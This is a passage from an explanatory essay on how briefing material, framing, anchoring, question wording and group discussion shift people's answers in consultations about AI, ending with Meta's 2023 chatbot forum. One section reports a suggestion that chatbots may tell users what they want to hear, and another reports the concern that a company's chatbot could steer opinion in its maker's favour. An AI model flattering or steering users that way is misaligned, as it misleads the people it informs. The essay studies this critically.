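| Privacy matters less | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | −1 × 0.6 = −0.6 | +1.4 |
| Both | 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | +3.0 |

The new facts might be results from a trial of the assistant. The lower privacy weight might come from a cheerful demonstration in which nobody mentions privacy. Few surveys could distinguish an answer of 1.5 from one of 1.4, even though the man has learned something only from the trial results.

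The same split works for any number of consequences. If beliefs change by Δb and weights by Δw, the new answer is Σ (w + Δw)(b + Δb). Multiplying this out and subtracting the old answer gives:

ΔA = Σ w·Δb + Σ b·Δw + Σ Δw·Δb

The belief-driven change, Σ w·Δb, is the effect of new beliefs at the original weights. The weight-driven change, Σ b·Δw, is the effect of new weights at the original beliefs. The joint part, Σ Δw·Δb, appears only when the belief and the weight for the same consequence both change. When the man changes both, his answer rises by 3.4, with 1.9 from beliefs, 1.8 from weights and −0.3 from the joint part. The joint part is negative because he now thinks a loss of privacy is less likely but also cares less about it, so the reassurance raises his answer by less. The arithmetic does not determine whether the −0.3 belongs to beliefs or to weights. Counting beliefs first gives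 1.9 for beliefs and 1.5 for weights, while counting weights first gives 1.6 for beliefs and 1.8 for weights.

Nobody does this sum in their head, and people leave out consequences they aren't thinking about. If privacy hadn't occurred to the man, his answer would have been 2.0. A briefing that only mentioned privacy would lower his answer to −0.4, even if he would have put the risk at 0.6 all along. The formula counts this as a weight-driven change, from 0 to −4. Zaller's account of opinion would also predict this shift.

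New beliefs can change people's answers without improving them, since the beliefs may be false or one-sided. People may also change how much weight they give to different concerns, and this doesn't always distort their answers, because listening to others sometimes makes them realise they had given too little thought to someone else's interests.

### Facts without discussion

Dutch researchers have built something close to this sum into a questionnaire. *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation* (de Best-Waldhober and Daamen, 2006) reports a late 2004 survey of 995 people about six technologies that capture carbon dioxide and store it underground. Working at home on a computer, participants read about 8 to 12 aspects and consequences of each technology and rated each one from −9 (a very big disadvantage) to 9 (a very big advantage). They then graded the technology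 as a whole out of 10, where 6 is a pass, as in Dutch schools. For a plan to generate electricity in small fuel cells, the cut in emissions averaged 6.5 and the rise in energy bills averaged −3.9.

A separate sample of 327 people graded the same technologies without this material. Depending on the technology, 60% to 91% said they had never heard of it, yet 63% to 77% graded it. The researchers asked for the grades again within 12 minutes, after either a little information or an annoying, unrelated task. The first grade explained only 9% of the variation in the second (a correlation of 0.3). Most of these answers look like non-attitudes, and de Best-Waldhober and Daamen call them "totally worthless" for predicting what the public will think later.

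The information made a modest difference to the grades. The informed group gave all six technologies average grades between 5.9 and 6.5, while the uninformed group graded every coal technology below 6. People's ratings of the separate consequences predicted their overall grades only moderately well, and for the fuel cells no single consequence had a correlation above 0.38 with the grade. The researchers suggest that some arguments people cared about were missing, or that people hadn't quite made up their minds. The ratings also combine how much people care about a consequence with how likely they think it is. A person who rates higher bills at −2 may not mind paying, or may not believe that bills will rise.

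To keep the briefing balanced, the team got its facts from fourteen experts at institutions that included ministries, a gas producer and an environmental group, and had seven experts check the result. Psychologists put it into plain language, and a committee that included two people from Shell judged it impartial. But reviewers can approve every sentence of a briefing and still leave the choice of options to the designer. Here the question was which carbon capture technology the Netherlands should use, so wind, nuclear power and using less energy weren't among the options. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen warn that the grades might change if such alternatives were included. A later questionnaire, *Informed public opinion in the Netherlands*, included two carbon capture options alongside wind, biomass, nuclear power and energy efficiency.

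More knowledge doesn't necessarily bring more approval, either. Before the Dutch study was published, US polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology, which is engineering materials at the scale of atoms, mostly liked it. Many commentators expected everyone else to like it too once they learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested this on about 1,850 Americans in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. Around 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new treatments for disease, and one on risks, such as harm from breathing in particles. Everyone then rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a four-point scale, with higher scores favouring the benefits.

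The average was 2.66 without the two paragraphs and 2.65 with them, which hid opposite shifts in two groups. The researchers had also measured how much participants favoured individual freedom over collective responsibility, and hierarchy over equality. Among those who favoured individual freedom and hierarchy, the average was 2.65 without the paragraphs and 2.81 with them. Among those who favoured collective responsibility and equality, it was 2.73 without them and 2.57 with them. The groups and the shifts were small, and the shifts passed a one-sided significance test, which is a fairly lenient standard.

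Kahan and colleagues think that people believe the facts that suit their values, so two people can read the same page and come away with different beliefs. But two readers' answers can also move in opposite directions when neither has distorted anything. Suppose both learn the same thing, and each raises their belief in the benefits by 0.2 and their belief in the risks by 0.2. One gives benefits a weight of 5 and risks −2, and the other gives them 2 and −5. If each reader's answer is the weighted sum of these beliefs, the first reader's rises by 0.6 and the second's falls by 0.6. One question about whether benefits outweigh risks therefore can't distinguish biased reading from different priorities.

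The experiment also suggests why the earlier polls were misleading. Of the people who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the same people were less worried about mad cow disease, nuclear power and the internet, which knowing about nanotechnology can hardly explain. They had probably learned about it because they liked technology. People who sign up for online studies of AI lean optimistic about it, and they may likewise sign up because they like technology.

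In *'I reject your reality and substitute my own!'*, Brunsting, de Best-Waldhober and Terwel (2013) compared Dutch people's scores on a knowledge test with their attitudes toward carbon storage, and found that knowing more about it did little to make people favour it.

The choice of facts can change an answer a great deal. Ajzen, Brown and Rosenthal (1996), in *Information Bias in Contingent Valuation*, gave 192 students a fake newspaper article about a plan to build a campus cinema. In the first version, a university spokesperson explained that existing rooms were inadequate and that the cinema would show art films and students' own work. In the second, the spokesperson admitted that there were plenty of cinemas nearby and promised comfortable seats. The students then stated the most they would pay towards the cinema each semester. The average was $18.79 after the first version and $7.78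 after the second.

People with a stake in the matter were easier to sway than people without one. Half of the students read that the cinema would open in about 18 months, and the other half that it would take about four and a half years, by which time they would have left. Students who might use the cinema valued it at about $16 more after reading the strong article than after reading the weak one. Among those who wouldn't use it, the difference was about $6. Ajzen and colleagues explain that people read more carefully when something affects them, so the quality of the arguments makes more difference. A designer therefore can't assume that attentive participants will correct for a slanted briefing.

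Students who had no stake in the cinema were more influenced by an exercise everyone did before reading the article, unscrambling sentences that were mostly about either helping others or self-reliance. Among students who wouldn't use the cinema, those given the sentences about helping others averaged about $15.60, compared with $8.90 for those given the ones about self-reliance. Among students who might use it, the two averages were within 50 cents. The sentences weren't about cinemas and had no significant effect on how good an idea students thought the cinema was, so this looks like a weight-driven change. This is the least secure of the findings, because researchers have since failed to replicate many experiments that use hints of this kind.

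The effect of the articles is harder to call a bias, because they described rather different cinemas. Someone who believes each article should pay more for a cinema that fills a gap than for one that doesn't. The experiment does show how far a designer can move an answer by choosing the selling points. Ajzen and colleagues suspect that no description is entirely free of bias, and recommend collecting answers under more than one version of the description.

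People's beliefs can also shift without any new facts. In *Explaining the discrepancy between intentions and actions*, Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal (2004) compared a hypothetical vote on a payment with one where people had to pay. In the hypothetical vote, people had more favourable beliefs in mind and overstated what they would give. Asking people to correct for this brought their beliefs and intentions into line with those of people who had to pay. Most questions about what AI should do are also hypothetical.

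### Separating discussion from the rest of a session

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after a full session with briefing material, small groups and experts. If their answers change, any of these could be the cause. So could the invitation, which may prompt people to follow the news or talk to their families.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, isolated part of the effect of deliberation while still giving everyone the full session. In March 2002, 133 people from the New Haven, Connecticut, area spent a weekend on two local issues: how much service the airport should offer, and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone had received briefing material on both issues at home. On Saturday morning, half of the small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport and questioned experts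 about it, while the other half did the same for tax sharing. Everyone then filled in the survey, and the groups swapped issues. When they took that survey, the two halves had had the same preparation and differed only in the issue they had worked on that morning.

Nearly all the change in opinion on tax sharing came from the morning session. The researchers scored opinions from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning more support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over leaving each town in control of its revenue. People who had discussed tax sharing moved up by 0.313, while people who had discussed the airport moved down by 0.012. By the end of the weekend, after the groups swapped topics and had a final session on both issues, the people who had started with the airport had moved up by 0.318.

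The booklet that arrived by post apparently did very little on its own. People who discussed tax sharing also learned far more about it. Their correct answers to two factual questions rose by 40 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the others. So the experiment doesn't show that talking matters more than facts. The morning included facts, experts and conversation, and Farrar and colleagues acknowledge they can't say how much each contributed.

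Opinions on the airport changed less. On a similar scale, support for expanding the service over ending it fell from 0.540 to 0.434, and nearly all of the change came before the Saturday survey. People who had discussed the airport moved by 0.168 and the others by 0.085, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Yale Daily News reported that 73% of participants supported expansion both before and after the weekend, although the share who agreed strongly fell from 49% to 41%. People had already heard most of the arguments about the airport. Farrar and colleagues point out that the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times. They think much of the small change in opinion on the airport came from reading the booklet and from talking to friends, relatives and colleagues beforehand.

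In 2003, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reached a similar conclusion about an Australian citizens' jury. The jury considered the future of a disputed road through the Queensland rainforest, and its members' views changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer argued that much deliberation happens in people's heads before any debate starts. The jury was very small, so the result is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

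An experiment in Tanzania suggests the opposite. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed about 2,000 adults nationwide on how to use the revenue from newly discovered natural gas. Some watched a documentary about gas policy, some watched it and then spent two days in small-group discussions and question sessions with experts, and a control group did neither. The two groups that saw the film did about equally well on a knowledge test. The film alone had no detectable effect on opinions, but the people who also deliberated became more supportive of independent oversight, limits on government borrowing and selling gas abroad. They also turned sharply against distributing the revenue to households as cash. Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017), in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, found that these changes didn't spread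 to people in the same communities who hadn't taken part.

Since the two groups knew about the same amount, the facts in the test can't explain why only one of them changed its mind. That group may have changed how much weight it gave to different goals, or it may have changed beliefs that the test didn't cover. For example, someone might turn against cash payments after hearing that officials could steal the money, which is a change in belief, or after deciding that schools matter more than extra income, which is a change in weight. The people who deliberated also spent two days on the subject, so they had more time to think as well as more conversation.

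Much of the apparent disagreement among these studies about whether discussion matters comes from what each counts as information. In Tanzania it was a film, and in New Haven it was a booklet that some people may never have opened. The Australian jurors heard from witnesses and knew they would soon have to discuss the matter together, which gave them a reason to think it through. Familiarity with the issue matters too. The airport and the road were old local disputes, whereas few people had thought about tax sharing or gas revenue. Questions about how an AI system should behave are usually more like tax sharing, so experts and discussion probably have plenty of room to change the answers.

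Discussion can also change how people see the options relative to each other. The tax options can be placed on a line, from local control through voluntary and state-encouraged sharing to compulsory sharing. A person's ranking is single-peaked if they have a favourite and like the other options less the further those options are from it. Someone who likes local control best and compulsory sharing second doesn't fit this line. Farrar and colleagues looked for the line that fitted the most people. On tax sharing, the share who fitted rose from 52% to 80% over the weekend, and most of the rise in each half of the sample came when that half discussed the issue. On the airport, the share rose only from 77% to 81%.

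When participants agree on how to order the options along a single line, majority votes become more meaningful, because this rules out cases where one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Participants need to agree only on what the question is about, not on the answer. Farrar and colleagues offer several explanations for this agreement, including that participants work out a natural order themselves and that they pick up the one politicians and experts already use. If the second explanation is right, participants may be learning the designer's way of dividing up the subject.

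In Tanzania, the researchers assigned participants and facilitators to groups at random, and the groups didn't drift towards the views of their facilitator, their men or their initial majority. *Deliberative Distortions?*, which covers 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls, also finds no routine or strong tendency for confident people or group leaders to push others towards their own views. This is good evidence about what happens inside the small groups, but it is little help in judging the effect of the briefing material and expert panels, which are the same for everyone. If a panel leaves out an argument, every group will miss it, and comparing groups won't reveal the problem. Deliberation brought Tanzanians closer to the view of the country's policy elite on cash payments. Good arguments may have persuaded them, or the sort of people who get invited to speak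 on panels may have.

### A chatbot in place of the experts

Designers could save a lot of money by letting a chatbot do the teaching. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether conversations with language models change opinions the way deliberative polls do. It used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Just over half came from a forum on how chatbots should behave, and the rest were about taxes, benefits, voting and energy.

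The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans on Prolific and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after talking to the model. Three quarters discussed the topic, and the rest formed a control group that talked about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. Participants began with a suggested message, which they could edit, asking the model to be a discussion partner. The average conversation on the topic lasted ten minutes.

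About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, though some of that is ordinary variation in people's answers. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in the conversations, and the association was statistically significant for both sets of questions. There was no sign of this association in the control group, so neither answering the questions twice nor using a chatbot is enough to explain it.

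This complicates the lesson from Tanzania, since these people changed their answers without meeting an expert or another participant. One possible reason is that people in a conversation can ask about whatever puzzles them and have to put their own view into words, while someone watching a film can take it in passively. If so, discussion works partly by making people think actively, which doesn't always require a group. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing a film, a chatbot and a small group on the same questions.

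Talking to a chatbot doesn't seem to have all the effects of a group discussion. In the original deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points, while in the chatbot conversations it barely changed (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may be more likely than a political opponent to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. People may also find an opposing argument harder to dismiss when it comes from a neighbour who believes it. Designers who want people to take account of one another's interests would therefore still need to bring them together.

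Using a deliberative poll as the standard also has problems. Experts chose what went into the briefing material for those polls, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, and a language model may have learned from much the same sources. The poll and the model could then agree because both leave out the same thing. The six models had very similar effects on people's views, which eases the worry that one company's model has an unusual slant, but a designer who compares two chatbots might not notice a slant that both have. All six models were from 2025, and stronger ones may influence people differently.

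A chatbot tutor also gives each participant a different briefing, so reviewers can't check it before the session as they could a booklet. They can only read the transcript afterwards. This matters most when the subject is AI, because a company that uses its own chatbot to teach people about chatbots, and then asks them what chatbots should be allowed to do, has an interest in the answer. Hewitt and colleagues are especially concerned about this kind of case, where a model's influence differs from that of a deliberative poll in a way that benefits its maker.

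## How wording, examples and order steer an answer

Two designers who agree on every fact can still prepare very different sessions, because each has to word the facts, choose examples and decide what comes first. People often answer differently depending on how an issue is described or which side of it is stressed, which psychologists call a framing effect. Examples, numbers and questions shown earlier in a session can also change people's answers.

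### The same facts in different words

The best-known framing experiment comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes:

- Programme A would save 200 people.
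- Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

In this version, 72% chose A. Another group read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die. Under B, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose A.

In both versions, 200 people live and 400 die under A, while B saves 200 people on average. Someone who cares only about how many people live should choose the same programme both times. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss.

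The two versions may not be equivalent, though. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. Likewise, "400 people will die" could mean at least 400. Someone who reads the sentences this way has a good reason to choose A in the first version and B in the second.

The effect has held up, but it is smaller than it first appeared. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples as part of the Many Labs project. The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the samples. The difference between the two groups in standard deviations, known as d, was 1.13 in the original experiment and 0.60 in the replication. In percentage points, the gap shrank from 50 to at most about 29.

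Another experiment from the 1981 article also showed a smaller effect when it was repeated. People imagined buying a $15 item and a $125 item, and could save $5 on one of them by going to another branch of the shop 20 minutes away. If the saving was on the cheaper item, 68% said they would go, compared with 29% if it was on the more expensive one. When Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated this in *Many Labs 2* with about 7,200 people and updated prices, the figures were 49% and 32%. Wording clearly affects answers, but the 1981 percentages are a poor guide to how much.

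Descriptions of AI systems are easy to frame in this way. A designer can say that a chatbot answers 95% of medical questions correctly or that it gets one in twenty wrong. If people who read the second description vote for stricter rules than people who read the first, the facts can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same ones. A designer who collects answers to both versions can sometimes work out what people prefer regardless of the wording, but most exercises use only one version.

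### Different emphasis without a false sentence

Framing can also work by stressing one consideration over another. Suppose two designers each write a short briefing for people who will vote on whether 16-year-olds should have access to AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Both designers have the same survey of users.

The first one reads: "Many people have nobody to talk to in the evening. In a survey of users, half felt less lonely after a month with an AI companion. One in five found it hard to stop."

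The second one reads: "Some products are hard to put down. In a survey of users, one in five found it hard to stop using an AI companion after a month. Half felt less lonely."

Both briefings give the same two figures and would pass a fact-check. But the first encourages people to think of AI companions as a remedy for loneliness, while the second encourages them to think of cigarettes or slot machines.

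The weighted sum from the previous section shows how this could change a vote. Suppose a woman believes both figures whichever briefing she reads, and would normally give relief from loneliness a weight of 4 and dependence a weight of −10. Her answer is 4 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.2 = 0, so she is undecided. If the first briefing changes her weights to 5 and −8, her answer rises to 0.9 and she votes in favour. If the second changes them to 3 and −12, it falls to −0.9 and she votes against.

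It is harder to say that she made a mistake than that people did in the disease problem, where two descriptions of the same outcome led them to opposite choices. At least one of those choices must conflict with what they care about, but the second briefing may have reminded her of something she would want to consider. Either briefing could bring her closer to the view she would hold after a week's thought.

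There isn't an obvious neutral version to compare them with, either. A designer could delete both opening sentences, but one of the two figures would still have to come first. Without the figures, people would rely on whatever they had last heard about AI companions, perhaps an advertisement or a news story about a tragedy.

### A first number and the answers that follow

The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's betting experiments set prices by starting from the amount they could win, which was relevant to the bet. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested what happens when the starting number has nothing to do with the question.

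In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay for each. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. The offers were real, because any student might have to buy one of the products.

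Although the prices depended on an irrelevant number, they were consistent with each other. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, and explain it with an example. A student whose number ends in 25 might accept any price from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one. Suppose she is asked whether she would buy the ordinary wine for $25 and, with no firm basis for an answer, says yes. She then remembers that the ordinary wine is worth at least $25 to her, so the better one must be worth more. Her later answers follow sensibly from the first, which could easily have been different.

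The same thing happened with an experience people had just had. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When they later named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of different lengths, the first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups raised their prices by similar proportions for longer tones. The gap between them was no smaller after nine rounds.

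So consistent answers about AI don't prove that someone had a preference beforehand. Suppose a man watches a video in which an AI agent asks permission before spending more than $20. He then sets limits of $20 for groceries, $10 for subscriptions and $50 for travel. Another man sees a version in which the agent asks at $200, and he sets limits of $200, $100 and $500. Each man's answers are consistent, and both men trust the agent most with travel and least with subscriptions, but the second man's limits are ten times the first's.

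The order of the categories is probably the more trustworthy part of their answers. After a version of the noise experiment that used social security numbers, Ariely and colleagues asked people to rank the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The numbers had changed people's prices but had no detectable effect on this ranking.

Talking to other people doesn't necessarily help. Ariely and colleagues also had groups of six to eight students bid against one another to be paid for hearing the noise. Everyone in a group had first considered the same amount, either 10 cents or a dollar. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group became more alike, but the 10-cent and dollar groups did not converge. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. Participants in a familiarization session could likewise agree on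 an answer close to a number from a video they all watched.

### Anchored prices have not replicated well

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce these results. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis ran similar experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who got their numbers from a computer. When 78 students said how much they would pay for various products, those with the highest numbers offered about $28 for a keyboard and those with the lowest about $31. The correlations between number and price were all close to 0, which means almost no relationship. Ariely and colleagues had found correlations between 0.32 and 0.52, on a scale where 1 means that two things move together perfectly.

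When another 79 students named selling prices, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. Fudenberg and colleagues found no effect on the prices of simple lotteries. They used different products and ran their experiments in a laboratory instead of a classroom. They acknowledge that these differences might explain the results, but an effect that disappears after such changes is not very robust.

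Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014). They found a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. They also explained why a surprising first result deserves caution. Let π be the chance that an effect exists before anyone tests it, α the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't, and 1 − β the chance of detecting it if it does. After one positive result, the chance that the effect exists is:

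(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

Suppose that one in ten proposed effects of this kind is real, and that an experiment detects 80% of the real ones and gives a false positive for 5% of the others. One positive result then raises the probability that an effect is real from 10% to 64%. A second, independent positive result raises it to about 97%, so the first replication of a surprising finding is very valuable.

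The evidence for anchoring in general is much stronger than the evidence for anchored prices. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 1,280 comparisons between high and low anchors, reports an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations. The effect remains large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In the Many Labs project, people saw a number that was far too high or too low before estimating facts such as the population of Chicago. Their estimates differed greatly depending on which number they saw, with effects between 1.2 and 2.4 standard deviations.

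The meta-analysis also suggests why the prices were harder to replicate. Effects were weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people knew more about the subject. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same work, includes a new experiment with 1,968 people, which also found that knowledge made a difference.

Designers of sessions about AI still have reason to worry about anchoring, even though the social security experiment may have greatly exaggerated the effect of an arbitrary number. Two features of these sessions favour strong anchoring. First, numbers in briefing material are hardly ever random, so a participant who sees an agent ask for permission at $20 may reasonably assume that somebody had a reason for choosing $20, and use it as a hint about what is sensible. Second, participants tend to know little about the subject, which is why the designer is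 teaching them.

Examples without numbers may have a similar influence, such as the statements Huang and colleagues showed participants before asking them for their own principles. But the evidence on anchoring comes almost entirely from numerical judgements and doesn't show how much a written example changes what people write.

### Questions, answer options and instructions

Designers can also influence answers after the teaching is over. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said their country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. In practice, not allowing something is the same as forbidding it, but forbidding sounds harsher. Similarly, people might say a chatbot should not be allowed to flirt, but also reject a rule that forbids it.

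In 2014 Klein and colleagues reported this effect in 35 of their 36 samples, but their figures imply a gap of about 70 percentage points, which is hard to believe from changing one word. Comparing the "yes" answers to the two questions would produce a large gap even if the wording made no difference, because "yes" to one question means the opposite of "yes" to the other. The 16-point gap from 1941 is probably more reliable.

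The answer options can act as examples too. In a 1985 experiment, people reported how much television they watched each day. More of them reported over two and a half hours when most of the options were above that amount than when most were below it. They seem to have taken the middle of the scale as normal and placed themselves near it. The effect was nearly the same size in the replication (0.49 standard deviations) as in the original (0.50). A question about how often an AI companion should remind users that it isn't human could work the same way. "Every hour" looks lax if the options run from every message to every hour, but strict if they run from every hour to every month.

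People also judge things by comparison with whatever they are shown alongside. Klein and colleagues found in 2018 that people rated a friend as more generous for giving them an expensive scarf (an average of 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 6) than a cheap coat (4.6), even though the coat cost more. An annotator who rates a mediocre chatbot response after a run of terrible ones may score it too highly for the same reason.

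The order of questions sometimes matters, but the evidence is mixed. Around 1950, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters work in the United States if they had first said whether communist countries should admit American reporters. A replication that used North Korea also found this effect, at 0.30 standard deviations. People seem to think of a principle of fairness when they answer the first question and then apply it to the second. Something similar could happen if participants say whether a company's chatbot must reveal that it is an AI, and then whether customers must reveal that they have sent an AI agent to deal with the company.

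Another well-known effect did not replicate. In a 1991 experiment, the correlation between people's satisfaction with their relationship and their satisfaction with life was 0.67 when they answered the relationship question first and 0.32 when they answered it second. *Many Labs 2*, with about 7,500 people, found correlations of 0.38 and 0.44 respectively, a small difference in the opposite direction.

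Order can also affect a series of ratings. Ariely and colleagues asked people how much they would need to be paid to listen to noises of three lengths. Those who priced the ten-minute noise first asked for $5.16 to hear it, while those who priced it last, after two shorter ones, asked for $7.15. Both groups had little basis for their first price and then adjusted later prices from it. In another version, people considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different noises, in rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen all three amounts, but those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45. The first amount had more influence than the most recent one. If annotators behave similarly, the first few examples in their training matter more than the rest.

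The wording of an instruction can change which features people pay attention to. In one of the 2018 experiments, people sorted pictures, such as drawings of flowers, into two groups. They could sort by a single feature that every member of a group had, such as stem length, or by overall resemblance. They used the single feature 64% of the time when asked which group a picture "belongs to", but 44% of the time when asked which group it was "more similar to". A developer who asks annotators whether a response "breaks the rule on medical advice" may likewise get different labels from one who asks whether it is "like the bad examples".

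Some plausible influences on people's answers don't hold up when tested. A 1993 experiment suggested that people pay more attention to good points when choosing an option and to bad points when rejecting one. If so, it would matter whether annotators pick the better response or the worse one. In the replication, the effect was small and went the other way. The evidence for subtle hints has been especially weak. Pictures of the American flag did not make people more conservative, and unscrambling sentences about heat did not make them more worried about global warming. Designers should probably worry more about the words on a slide than the pictures.

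AI feedback data contains signs of these effects, but they are hard to separate from ordinary inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in the PluriHarms dataset that they considered the same in meaning but different in wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same annotator rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart on the 100-point scale. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request.

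The two reactor requests weren't quite the same, however. The first mentioned ignoring alarms, while the second mentioned maximising power output, which could sound like an ordinary engineering goal to someone reading quickly. No annotator in this dataset rated the same prompt twice, so nobody knows how many of the large gaps would have appeared with identical wording. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend testing whether ratings depend on presentation order, which would require a dataset with randomised order.

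### What weakens a frame

Most framing experiments show each person one version of a question, but in politics people usually hear more than one side. In 2004 Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested the effect of hearing both sides. They asked people whether a hate group should be able to hold a rally, presenting the question to some as a matter of free speech, to some as a matter of public safety, and to others with both arguments. People who heard one argument tended to move towards it, while those who heard both were more likely to answer in line with their own general principles.

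A briefing on AI companions that gives equal space to loneliness and dependence should therefore push people toward one side less than either of the two invented briefings would. It won't correct for anything both sides leave out, such as what the company does with the conversations.

Discussion can help too, depending on who takes part. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) had people read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some then discussed the issue in small groups. The framing effect survived discussion among people who had read the same article, but disappeared in groups that included readers of both. Druckman (2004) similarly found that, with problems like the one about the disease, talking to people who had seen the other version greatly reduced the effect, as did reading the other version oneself.

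The small groups in a familiarization session usually share one briefing, like the groups in which everybody had read the same article. Their agreement on an unfamiliar subject such as AI agents is therefore weak evidence that the briefing was balanced.

Framing effects can also be short-lived. When Druckman and Nelson contacted their participants again ten days later, the effect of the articles had gone. This is reassuring for anyone worried that a session will permanently change what people think, but less so for anyone using the answers, because organisers usually collect them within hours of the briefing. A developer may therefore train a model on an answer that the participant would no longer give a week later.

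## What deliberative polls on AI found

A deliberative poll can show how much a full session changes opinions about AI, but not whether the reading, the experts or the discussion changed them. The most detailed results come from a forum on chatbots that Meta held in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives before-and-after figures for nearly every question, and for most of them it also gives figures for people who weren't taught.

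### A weekend on chatbots

Meta chose four countries where it has many users. The forum had 1,545 participants (336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States) and a control group of 1,108. Each country's sample was recruited separately and met in its own language, so Chang and colleagues treat the forum as four polls.

The agenda had 38 proposals on questions such as which sources a chatbot should use, whether it should seem human, and whether people should be able to use one as a romantic partner. The briefing material gave arguments for and against each. An advisory committee checked the material and provided many of the experts, so anything it overlooked could have been missing from both. Participants met by video in 166 groups of about ten, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, an announcement from the centre that houses the lab. Software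 managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was rude.

After the weekend, more people in every country thought AI had a positive impact, and more had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot:

| | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Has used a chatbot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
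| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

All eight increases are statistically significant. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, saw the more positive views as a sign of the value of informed discussion "in shaping public opinion". But Chang and colleagues give control figures only for the proposals, not for these two questions, so readers can't tell how much of either increase would have happened without the session.

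Some of the change probably would have happened anyway. The share of people who have ever used a chatbot can hardly go down, and Chang and colleagues note that many participants tried one after being invited. An invitation to a weekend about chatbots gives people a good reason to try one, even if they never read the briefing. Trying one may also have changed their opinions. Someone who gets a useful recipe from ChatGPT the night before the forum may like AI more without learning anything from the experts.

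Participants became more critical of chatbots on some questions and more favorable on others. In the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3% to 69.0%. In Spain, the share who thought chatbots would make people feel less lonely rose from 43.6% to 54.2%. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes Meta's next forum on AI, held in October 2024 with about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Support for a similar statement about loneliness fell at that forum. The countries, the briefing and the technology had all changed since 2023, and any of these could explain the difference.

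### What people learned, and how the undecided made up their minds

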